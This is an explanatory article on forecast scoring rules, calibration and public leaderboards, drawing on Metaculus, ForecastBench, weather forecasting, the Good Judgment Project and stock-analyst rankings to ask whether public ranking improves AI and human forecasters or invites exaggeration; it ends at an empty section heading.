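# Whether public grading makes AI forecasters more accurate or teaches them to game the score

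## How are forecasts scored, and what does a public ranking add?

An AI forecaster is a computer system, usually built on one or more large language models, that assigns probabilities to future events, such as a central bank cutting its rate by March or a ceasefire lasting the month. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can compare them with the forecasts. The forecasts and outcomes together make up a track record, which a scoring rule turns into a number. Several organisations now publish these numbers in tables that rank AI systems alongside people.

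In the 20 August standings of the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, a bot named laertes was first with 660.6 points and another bot, cassi, was fourth with 556.7 (reproduced in de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Is laertes the better forecaster, and would either bot's probabilities be any worse if nobody published the standings? Brier (1950) raised a similar worry about weather forecasting in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He observed that a forecaster often finds it easier to work out how a forecast will affect his score than to work out the weather, and may end up letting the scoring system "do the forecasting for him".

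### Two scores for the same forecasts

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over the questions. Lower is better. Perfect foresight gets 0, and saying 50% every time gets 0.25. (Brier's own formula added the gap for rain to the gap for no rain, so the figures in his paper are double the modern ones. The figures from it below are on the modern scale.)

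The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never positive, so flipping the sign gives a loss that one can read like a Brier score. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, give probabilities for the same five events:

| Event | Happened? | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's squared gap | B's squared gap | A's log loss | B's log loss |
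|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 65% | 0.003 | 0.123 | 0.051 | 0.431 |
| 2 | No | 5% | 40% | 0.003 | 0.160 | 0.051 | 0.511 |
| 3 | Yes | 90% | 60% | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.105 | 0.511 |
| 4 | No | 10% | 35% | 0.010 | 0.123 | 0.105 | 0.431 |
| 5 | Yes | 3% | 30% | 0.941 | 0.490 | 3.507 | 1.204 |
| Average | | | | 0.193 | 0.211 | 0.764 | 0.617 |

A wins on the Brier score and B wins on the logarithmic score. Nearly all of A's loss comes from the fifth event, which happened after A gave it a 3% chance. The Brier loss on a single event is at most 1, but the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calculates that a forecaster who goes from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if she is right and loses a further 2.3 if she is wrong. Metaculus still uses logarithmic scores, and it only accepts binary forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%. In a note on its scoring changes, Metaculus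 said it chose logarithmic scores because it is interested in rare, consequential events, where the difference between 1% and 5% matters a good deal.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in how they weight the thresholds at which people act on a forecast. A city might salt its roads at a 10% chance of ice, for example, while an investor might buy at 60%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), building on work by Mark Schervish, explains that scores of this family amount to adding up the losses of such users over all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold t equally. The logarithmic score weights it by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. Which table of A and B is more appropriate therefore depends on who will use the forecasts, and for what.

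### Why an honest report gets the best expected score

Under both rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and this matters more than how the rules differ. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

For the Brier score the proof takes a line. Let p be the forecaster's belief and q her report. She expects the event with probability p, at a cost of (1 − q)², and its absence with probability 1 − p, at a cost of q². Her expected loss is

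p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not contain q, so the report cannot change it. The first term is a square and is zero only when q = p, so an honest report minimizes the expected loss. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting 60% raises it to 0.22, reporting 50% or 90% raises it to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. The expected logarithmic loss is also lowest at q = p. With the same belief, it is 0.61 for an honest report and 0.76 for a report of 90%.

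Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. One example is a rule that penalizes the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected loss is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which at p = 0.7 is 0.7 − 0.4q. This is lowest at q = 1, so a forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting 100%. Metaculus makes the same point with a die. If the score is the probability given to the actual outcome, and higher is better, a forecaster who correctly puts the chance of a six at 17% averages 0.72, while one who says 5% averages 0.80.

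A scoring rule can also lose propriety by accident. ForecastBench, a public benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters (people chosen for their top accuracy in earlier tournaments), reports a "Brier Index", which is one minus the square root of the average Brier score, as a percentage. Taking the root keeps the order of scores already earned but can change the order of expected scores, so *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, is wrong to argue that the index stays strictly proper because it never changes the order of two scores. A reader of their post pointed out that on a single question the index reduces to the plain gap between forecast and outcome, which rewards false certainty. Averaging over hundreds of separate questions makes the distortion small, so the practical harm to ForecastBench is probably slight.

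The timing of a question's resolution can also distort forecasters' incentives. For example, the question of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve Yes early but can resolve No only at the end. If a site averaged a forecaster's scores only up to the day of resolution, she could benefit from starting near 100% and lowering her forecast later, whatever she believed. Metaculus prevents this by scoring each day between an early resolution and the scheduled close as zero.

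The Metaculus Cup awards points using the Peer score, a relative version of the logarithmic score. On each question, the site subtracts the average score of everyone else from the entrant's score and multiplies by 100. The tournament total is the weighted sum of these results. The subtraction gives entrants no reason to misreport their beliefs, because an entrant's forecast doesn't affect the others' scores. A total of 660 measures how far an entrant beat the field, so the same forecasts would earn fewer points against a stronger field.

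### Calibration and resolution

An average Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution but does not show them separately. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into components that measure each.

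Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Group k holds a share wₖ of all forecasts, each of which states qₖ, and the events in it happen with frequency oₖ. Let ō be the frequency over all questions. Within a group the average squared gap is oₖ(1 − qₖ)² + (1 − oₖ)qₖ². This is the expression from the proof of propriety with a frequency in place of a belief, so it equals (qₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ). Averaging over the groups, and splitting the second term once more, gives the decomposition, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives by the same steps:

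Brier score = Σwₖ(qₖ − oₖ)² − Σwₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so a good forecaster wants it to be small. Uncertainty depends on the questions, not the forecaster. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the split to strictly proper scores in general, so it is not limited to scores based on squared error.

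Now take a hundred days, thirty of them rainy, and a forecaster who says 30% every morning. Her calibration is perfect and her forecasts are useless for deciding which day to carry an umbrella. Her colleague says 90% on forty of the days, of which 24 turn out wet, and 10% on the other sixty, of which 6 do. He is badly overconfident about rain, and he still beats her:

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
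|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 90% on 40 days, 10% on 60 | 0.036 | 0.060 | 0.186 |
| 60% on the same 40 days, 10% on 60 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.150 |
| 100% on the same 40 days, 10% on 60 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.214 |

The uncertainty term is 0.21 in every row, which is also the constant forecast's score. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) counts a forecast as useful if it scores below this, which happens when resolution exceeds the reliability term. The colleague meets this test at 90% and fails it at 100%, though he separates the days equally well both times.

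The third row shows why resolution is worth more than reliability. A forecaster who notices that his "90%" forecasts come true only 60% of the time can relabel them afterwards and improve the score without knowing any meteorology. The forecast-verification specialists Zhu and Ebert write that reliability can be statistically "enforced", but no such correction improves resolution. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, it rained on 7% of the occasions when the forecast was below 20% and on only half of those when it was 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wet periods from dry ones, but their scale needed adjusting. Brier also scored ten actual forecasts from a spell in which it rained three times. They averaged about 0.095, against 0.21 for a constant forecast of 30%. A calibration chart alone would not have shown that gap, and there are subtler ways than a constant forecast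 to look calibrated without knowing much.

### What a public table changes

A public leaderboard usually combines four things that an organiser could do separately. The organiser can keep score privately, show each forecaster their own results, publish the results under the forecasters' names, and reward rank with money, a title or an invitation.

If a leaderboard introduces all of these at once and forecasts then improve, nobody can tell which one caused the improvement. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared public reports on the performance of Wisconsin hospitals with reports sent privately to the hospitals. Publication appeared to prompt additional improvement work in areas where performance was low. Forecasters may respond differently from hospitals, and improvement work doesn't guarantee better performance,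 but the design separates the effect of publicity from that of feedback. ForecastBench lets teams enter anonymously, so their scores can be public without affecting their reputations.

Rewarding forecasters for their rank can reward luck. When Metaculus tried ranking its users by average Peer score, the top users had answered fewer than five questions and had been extremely lucky. After it set a minimum of 30 questions, the top places went to people who had answered 30 to 40. The site settled on adding zeros to every shorter record until it reaches 40 questions. A ranking also has to put somebody first, and it doesn't show by how much. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. Chance would routinely produce a gap that size between equally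 good teams. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) likewise gave confidence intervals that overlap substantially for many of the leading entries.

The more serious difficulty is that a proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only from someone who wants the best expected score. A forecaster who wants to come first can often improve her chances by exaggerating. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that organisers outside the laboratory rarely pay forecasters according to their scores and mostly run competitions. The Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical tournament, gave its top 2% the title of superforecaster and a paid trip to a conference. Metaculus compromises in its tournaments by dividing the prize money in proportion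 to the square of each forecaster's total score, if that total is positive. It calls this rule "essentially proper" as long as there are many independent questions.

If the average Brier score on a public table falls over a year, the first thing to check is whether the questions changed. If the events asked about used to happen 30% of the time and now happen 10% of the time, the score from always forecasting the base rate drops from 0.21 to 0.09 with no gain in skill. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of forecasting situations. To account for this, ForecastBench adjusts its scores for difficulty, and the Peer score compares entrants question by question.

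With the questions held equal, a better average score may mean that the forecasters learned something or tried harder, as the organiser hopes, or that the weak ones left. Five forecasters with scores of 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.32 average 0.22. If the one with 0.32 gives up, the average improves to 0.195, though no one has made a better forecast. Following the same forecasters over time guards against mistaking such departures for improvement.

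A public ranking does not stop forecasters from misreporting their beliefs to score better. For example, a ranking might score forecasters by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. Forecasters who believe that events are 70% likely, and are right about that, will report 100% once they understand the rule. Their average score in the ranking improves from 0.42 to 0.30, but their Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30, and readers can no longer tell their likely events from their near-certain ones.

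## Do forecasters improve when someone keeps score?

Optimists and skeptics used to disagree about how accurate political experts' predictions were, and Tetlock writes in *The problem with punditry* that nobody could tell who was right "because no one was keeping score". Optimists assumed that pundits who reached the opinion pages must have good track records, since editors would otherwise have dropped them. Skeptics thought the media catered to popular prejudice, so famous pundits might even be less accurate than obscure ones.

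The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored experts' predictions for about twenty years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. By 2003 he had analyzed more than 82,000 predictions from 284 experts in politics, academia, business and journalism, according to WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*. Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. Ratings of 8, 1 and 1 meant probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, which Tetlock could check against events.

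The results favored the skeptics. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes Louis Menand's review of Tetlock's book, which says that the better known and more frequently quoted the experts were, the less reliable their predictions tended to be. In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock explains that sounding unsure is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants media attention, which would mean the news media were already ranking experts by how firmly they spoke.

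This is a correlation, and it could arise because confident people become famous or because famous people become overconfident. Tetlock also had no comparison group of experts who saw their scores, so we can't tell from his study whether seeing them would have helped. He ended the book by proposing that experts should be publicly accountable for their claims. Evidence on whether that would work has to come from fields where forecasters learn how they did.

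### Weather forecasters and the rain bias

The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965 (*Probability Forecasting in Meteorology*, 1984). A forecaster who gives Tuesday a 30% chance of rain knows by Tuesday night whether it rained, and she makes hundreds of such forecasts a year. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American operational and experimental programs that forecasters can state such probabilities with good calibration. In a sample they examined, the forecasts were also informative, with an average squared error about 31% lower than a forecaster would get by always stating the long-run frequency of rain.

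The weather forecasters in Brier's 1950 paper were much less well calibrated than later ones. Feedback may explain the improvement, but forecasters also gained computer models and statistical guidance in those decades, and there was no control group that went without feedback. Other occupations provide some evidence that feedback helps. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) notes that earlier studies also found good calibration among expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who get clear results repeatedly.

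The Weather Channel, a private American broadcaster, had the same quick feedback and still published badly calibrated forecasts. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) covers its forecasts for 42 locations from November 2004 to January 2006. The Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained on 5.5% of those occasions.

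The best-known explanation is that the Channel was pleasing its audience. Curry (2012), in *The weatherman is not a moron*, reproduces this argument from an article by the statistician Nate Silver. Viewers don't mind when forecast rain doesn't come, but they curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Channel, told Silver that if its precipitation forecasts were unbiased, "we'd probably be in trouble".

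A short calculation shows how strong this pressure would have to be. Suppose a forecaster penalizes herself by the squared gap, but counts unexpected rain as k times as bad as an unneeded umbrella. If she believes the chance of rain is p and reports q, her expected penalty is kp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest at

q = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

Turning an honest 5.5% into 20% takes a k of about 4.3. The same k would turn an honest 40% into 74%, yet Bickel and Kim found that the Channel's same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated. A constant fear of complaints therefore fits the data poorly. The explanation would fit better if viewers resented rain only on days forecast to be dry.

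Bickel and Kim suggest a more mundane cause. The Channel's forecasters adjusted the probability only indirectly, by changing the verbal forecast, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest change to the underlying weather variables that would match the new words. The program classed anything up to 29% as dry and seems to have treated all dry probabilities as nearly equivalent, which would explain why the errors cluster at the low end. Bickel and Kim learned about the procedure from Rose, who also gave Silver the remark about trouble. Both accounts may be partly true.

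The Channel's reluctance to forecast 50% is a clearer case of an audience influencing forecasts. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) report in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* that the Channel avoided 50% because it believed users would take that to mean it didn't know. Rain fell in only about 22% of the forecast periods, so a 50% forecast would in fact have been a strong statement. The paper concludes that the policy made the forecasts worse.

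Their newer data, from 2008 to 2010, also show a shift in the rain bias. In the warm months, the Channel's next-day forecasts had been 6.4 percentage points too high on average and were now 0.6 points too high. In the cool months, the excess had grown from 1.4 points to 3.2. The first paper might have prompted some of this, since the researchers worked closely with Rose and hoped the Channel would use their results. But the second paper covers 734 stations instead of 42, and a before-and-after comparison of one company can't separate the effect of outside scrutiny from that of ordinary software changes.

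The National Weather Service, by contrast, underestimated the chance of rain. Its next-day forecasts for the warm months averaged 18.9%, but it rained 22.0% of the time. Part of that gap arose because the Service usually left 10% chances off its web page and Bickel and colleagues counted the blanks as zero.

### Training and teams in the Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a forecasting tournament among five university-based groups. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to different working conditions, which makes its results much easier to interpret than those from weather forecasting. Over two years its forecasters gave probabilities for 199 geopolitical questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could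 update their forecasts at any time.

Mellers and colleagues tested two things by random assignment:

- **Training.** Some forecasters took a 45-minute online course in probability. It taught them to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. In the first year another group took a course on imagining scenarios, and a third group got no training.
- **Teams.** Some forecasters worked alone. Others worked in online teams of up to 25 people (15 in the second year), where they could share news and criticize each other's reasoning. In the first year a third group worked alone but saw the distribution of other people's forecasts.

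The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts between a question's opening and closing. Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original formula, so the figures here are half of theirs.

| Second-year condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
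| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, probability training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks, training improved the score of people working alone by 0.015. Putting untrained people in teams improved it by 0.035, and training and teams together improved it by 0.055. The first-year figures for those weeks were similar, at 0.020, 0.035 and 0.050. An untrained person working alone in the first week of a question scored 0.230, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

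Seeing other people's forecasts helped less than talking to them. In the middle weeks of the first year, seeing others' forecasts improved untrained forecasters' scores by only 0.005, compared with 0.035 for working in teams. Within teams, people who wrote more comments were somewhat more accurate, though this may be because keen forecasters comment more.

Participants chose which questions to answer, so a group could have looked good by picking easy ones. Mellers and colleagues therefore also compared scores standardized within each question, and the effects of training and teamwork remained. The second-year estimate for training is probably a little low, because some people in the "no training" group had taken the scenario course the year before. Training improved resolution and calibration in both years. Teamwork improved resolution in both years and calibration in the second.

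Mellers and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to forecasters' failure to update their predictions. When forecasters said 100% soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% near the end.

These are good experiments, but they did not test whether keeping score helps. All forecasters saw their own Brier scores, and every condition had a leaderboard showing the scores of its top 10%. Forecasters were paid $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy. The leaderboards may have made everyone try harder or exaggerate, but either effect would leave the differences in the table much the same. Mellers and colleagues suggest that clear feedback contributed to their forecasters' good calibration. That is plausible given the record of weather forecasters, but the experiment had no group without feedback for comparison.

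### Why the top forecasters should have slipped back

The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. After the first year, the project put its 60 best performers, the superforecasters, in five teams of twelve. In the middle weeks of second-year questions, they beat the ordinary trained teams by 0.045, almost as much as those trained teams beat untrained people working alone. Much of the superforecasters' advantage came from better resolution.

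A year's score depends on luck as well as skill. In September 2011, for example, forecasters in the tournament had to estimate the chance of a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the historical rate, and sensibly lowered the figure as the weeks passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.66 averaged by untrained people working alone (lower scores are better).

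Anyone at the top of a ranking has probably had more good luck than bad, and the luck is unlikely to repeat. People picked for an extreme score should therefore score closer to the average the next time, even if their skill hasn't changed. This is called regression to the mean. If scores are equally spread out in both years and r is the correlation between a person's scores in the two years, a group picked for its first-year scores should be about r times as far from the average in the second year. Suppose the whole field averages 0.20 in both years and the top group averages 0.12 in the first. If r is 0.5, the top group should average about 0.16 in the second year. If it averages 0.12 again, the 0.04 difference needs an explanation.

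In *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, Mellers et al. (2015) found no sign that superforecasters regressed to the mean in the second year, and they report that the pattern held two years in a row. They take this as evidence that forecasting is partly a skill and that elite teams made good forecasters better.

The first conclusion is well supported. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of the tournament's participants, also found that accuracy was surprisingly consistent over time. The second is likely, because a top group would stay on top without help only if skill explained nearly all of the first-year differences. But it is unclear how much the elite teams added, because the project did not assign people to them at random. To measure this, the project could have put a random half of the best 120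 people in elite teams, left the rest where they were, and compared the two halves.

Even that design would have tested several things at once. Superforecasters got talented teammates and a flattering title, and they also worked far harder than anyone else. They made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answered an average of 95 questions, compared with 61. Frequent updating matters a good deal when the score averages over every day a question is open. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the advantage came from the title, the part most like a public ranking. The superforecasters, who later became a yardstick for AI systems, were also selected for accuracy and then given unusually good conditions.

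Regression to the mean also tends to improve the scores of the worst performers. In the example above, a group that scored 0.28 in the first year should score about 0.24 in the second without learning anything. An organizer who publishes a ranking and sees the worst performers improve will tend to credit the ranking. To find out whether it helped, the organizer would need to compare them with similar poor performers whose results stayed private.

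Scores clearly helped the people running the tournament, whether or not they made the forecasters more accurate. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes such contests as a way to reveal which individuals, teams or algorithms give more accurate probabilities. The Good Judgment Project used first-year scores to pick its elite teams, and its best method for combining forecasts gave some people more weight than others. Readers of a public leaderboard can benefit in the same way, by listening to better forecasters, even if none of the forecasters improves.

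### Accountability for results or for reasoning

Psychologists have often doubted that judging people by results improves their thinking. In laboratory studies, being judged this way sometimes made people anxious, less attentive or more committed to past mistakes. Many researchers preferred to judge people by how they reached their decisions. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, concluded that accountability improves the calibration of probability estimates only under certain conditions.

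The Good Judgment Project tested this in its fourth year, from August 2014 to June 2015. It gave 1,850 people the same 90-minute training and randomly assigned them to three kinds of evaluation (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*). One group was accountable for outcomes and received Brier scores as questions resolved, along with an overall accuracy ranking. A second was accountable for process and received a monthly score out of 100 for how well its members worked. The hybrid group received both scores, weighted equally.

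Half of the process score came from behavior that had correlated with accuracy in the first three years of the tournament, such as updating often, following news links and citing sources. The other half came from trained forecasters. About eleven of them rated each written justification on how useful they found it and how well it applied the training.

Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages on the 0-to-1 scale. The outcome group scored 0.139, the hybrid group 0.149 and the process group 0.165. These figures are not comparable with the table above because averaging cancels out some individual errors. When forecasters were scored individually, the groups differed less. The process group scored about 0.009 worse than the outcome group, with the gap appearing on questions from later in the season, while the hybrid group did about as well as the outcome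 group. The late gap suggests that people held accountable for outcomes learned more from them over the season.

The process score also shows that grading people on a good indicator of accuracy may not make them more accurate. In every group, forecasts were more accurate among people who reported using the training guidelines more often. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to follow the guidelines, was the least accurate. Perhaps the link between guideline use and accuracy existed partly because careful people tended to use the guidelines, and rewarding their use did not make people more careful. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that better guidelines might have changed the result.

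Process accountability did make people explain themselves better. When other forecasters read the process group's justifications, they changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of these changes improved the forecast, whichever group wrote the justification. An organizer who wants forecasters to teach each other therefore has some reason to grade reasoning as well as accuracy.

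The result closest to a test of keeping score comes from a separate part of the study, where some forecasters had no accountability and received no feedback. Their averaged forecasts scored 0.206, against 0.141 for a comparison group that was held accountable for outcomes. The difference of 0.065 is more than twice the gap between the outcome and process groups in the main experiment.

The comparison is weak. The methods section describes random assignment between these two groups, but according to the results section, assignment to the group without accountability was not random and the groups were not well matched. The group without accountability also had no training. Chang and colleagues argue that this mattered little, because trained and untrained forecasters did equally well elsewhere in the study when they were held accountable for outcomes. Even if that is right, the group lacked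 both feedback and accountability, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

The main experiment has a similar limit. Forecasters in the process group learned how each question turned out but didn't see their Brier scores until the season was over. Those in the outcome group saw their scores and rank throughout and knew they were being judged on accuracy. The outcome group's better accuracy could come from that goal, the scores or the ranking.

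The benefit may also depend on the task. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse. Many questions on public forecasting sites are both highly random and politically charged.

None of these experiments varied who else could see a forecaster's results. To measure the effect of publicity, an organizer would have to give two randomly chosen groups the same private feedback and publish only one group's scores, much as the Wisconsin hospital study did.

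## What did published rankings do to stock analysts?

Stock analysts have worked under published rankings for more than fifty years, and a few votes sometimes decided who got a title.

These analysts work for banks and brokerages. Each covers about a dozen companies, forecasts their earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) and advises investors whether to buy, hold or sell each stock. Their main customers are fund managers, who can reward a brokerage for good research by paying commissions to trade through it.

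### How analysts become stars

The trade magazine *Institutional Investor* started the most prestigious ranking, in which fund managers and their in-house analysts vote for the best analysts in each industry. Jung, Lu and Wu (2019), in *How does reputational capital affect professional behavior?*, explain that votes count for more if the voter's firm manages more money. A first-place vote from the largest class of firm is worth 24 points, and a fourth-place vote from the smallest is worth 1. The top three analysts in each industry become stars, and anyone else within 35% of the third-place score is a runner-up. An industry can have more than fifty analysts, so most get no mention.

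Analysts with a star title at a leading investment bank earned 61% more than other analysts, after adjusting for experience and other differences, according to pay records cited in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts* (Yin and Zhang, 2014).

The survey now runs under the name Extel, and *Extel's 2025 All-America Research Providers Plus Hall of Fame & Rising Stars* (Bowen, 2025) announced its 54th edition. Extel weights votes by the commissions the voter's firm pays or, in some surveys, by the firm's assets. Banks campaign openly for votes. In its *2026 Extel All-America Research Survey* (2026), Wells Fargo asks clients for a "five-star vote" and lists the sectors in which to cast it. In 2019, China banned analysts from soliciting votes, according to *Analyzing the Analysts: Star Rankings and Analysts' Effort Allocation* (Wang, Chang and Wan, 2023).

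Voters say they care most about qualities such as industry knowledge, professionalism and access to company managers. *Does Competition Between Stars Increase Output?* (Aharoni, Shemesh and Zapatero, 2019) notes that forecast accuracy ranked 11th among their roughly dozen criteria in 2009 and 12th in 2010. The best-known ranking of forecasters therefore reflects customer satisfaction more than forecasting skill.

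Two other organizations rank analysts by formula. Kucheev, Ruiz and Sorensson (2015), in *Star sell-side analysts listed by Institutional Investor, The Wall Street Journal and StarMine*, describe how they do it:

- **StarMine**, a Thomson Reuters service, has given two sets of awards since 1998. Both start from the returns that an investor would have earned by following all of an analyst's recommendations. The stock-picking award then adds a second measure of returns, and the earnings award adds the accuracy and timing of earnings forecasts.
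- ***The Wall Street Journal*** began its ranking in 1993. It added up the one-day returns on each analyst's recommendations over a year, as if an investor had bought the day before each recommendation came out and sold at the end of the day it appeared.

The *Journal*'s formula was easy to game. If a takeover bid lifted a stock by 20% in the morning, an analyst who upgraded it that afternoon got credit for the whole rise, while an analyst who had recommended it a week earlier got none.

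### Does a high rank mean a better forecaster?

Stickel (1992), in *Reputation and Performance Among Security Analysts*, found that analysts whom *Institutional Investor* ranked as stars made more accurate earnings forecasts than other analysts, updated them more often and moved stock prices more. But they may have earned the title through skill, so this doesn't show whether the title itself improved their forecasts. The title could have helped, because company managers meet stars more often and are less likely to shut them out of conference calls after a negative rating.

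Using data from 1993 to 2005, *Are the Wall Street Analyst Rankings Popularity Contests?* (Emery and Li, 2009) found that factors reflecting recognition mostly determined which analysts became stars in the *Institutional Investor* and *Wall Street Journal* rankings. In the year after selection, neither group of stars forecast earnings better than analysts who weren't selected. *Institutional Investor*'s stars also did no better with their stock recommendations, and the *Journal*'s stars did significantly worse.

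The *Journal*'s ranking used a formula, but it could still be called a popularity contest because its entry rules favored analysts at large firms. According to a summary of the study from HKUST, a Hong Kong university, an analyst had to cover at least five qualifying stocks in an industry, normally including two of its ten largest. Only 1,370 of more than 4,000 analysts qualified in 2001. In *Rising and Senior Stars in European Financial Analyst Rankings*, Gresse and Porteu de La Morandière found that the size of the employer matters most in Europe, too. They also found that analysts needed skill to enter the *Institutional Investor* ranking but not to stay in it.

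Fang and Yasuda came to a more favorable view in *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?* (2013). They built imaginary portfolios from analysts' recommendations between 1994 and 2009. Investors who heard the advice before its release would have earned up to 0.6 percentage points a month more from *Institutional Investor* stars than from other analysts. Investors who waited for publication would have gained about 0.3 points, and only by following the buy recommendations of the top two analysts in each industry.

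The stars' advantage was about the same before they won the title as afterwards, so the title probably didn't create it. It also persisted after a rule adopted in 2000 barred companies from giving favored analysts information in private. Fang and Yasuda conclude that voters can recognize skill. Most of the voters are large investors who hear the advice early, so they may be good judges of how useful an analyst is to them.

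Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. Emery and Li scored each analyst separately on a year of recommendations, using a measure that penalizes volatile returns. Fang and Yasuda pooled all the star analysts. One analyst's yearly returns are very noisy, and pooling cancels much of that noise, which makes a small real advantage easier to detect.

Kucheev and colleagues compared all the rankings over the same period, roughly 2002 to 2014. The table uses figures from the published version of their study. It shows the monthly return from buying the stocks each group recommended and betting against those it said to sell, after subtracting the part that general market patterns would explain.

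| Analysts | Calendar year before the ranking | Year after the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Not stars | 0.40% | 0.47% |
| *Institutional Investor* stars | 0.40% | 0.14% |
| StarMine stars for earnings forecasts | 0.59% | 0.97% |
| StarMine stars for stock picking | 1.91% | 0.54% |
| *Wall Street Journal* stars | 2.11% | 0.63% |

The *Journal*'s stars were 1.71 points ahead of analysts without a title in the year before the ranking and 0.16 points ahead in the year after it. Regression to the mean would produce a drop that large if scores were mostly luck, with a correlation of only about 0.1 between an analyst's results in the two years. Superforecasters, by contrast, showed no sign of falling back towards the average. However, regression to the mean can't explain Emery and Li's finding that the *Journal*'s stars later did worse than other analysts, because it only moves scores back towards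 the average.

StarMine's earnings award was the only one whose winners were clearly ahead the following year. Kucheev and colleagues suggest that a ranking depends less on luck when it counts forecast accuracy as well as returns. The exact order of the groups is less reliable, because the 2015 working paper, which counted "hold" ratings as advice to sell, put the *Journal*'s stars first.

*Institutional Investor*'s stars came last, mainly because the stocks they said to sell earned slightly more than expected. Their buy recommendations did at least as well as other analysts'. This partly agrees with Fang and Yasuda, who found that ordinary investors benefited only from the buy recommendations. The two studies used different comparison groups, because Kucheev and colleagues left out companies that no star covered.

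### Careers that reward optimism

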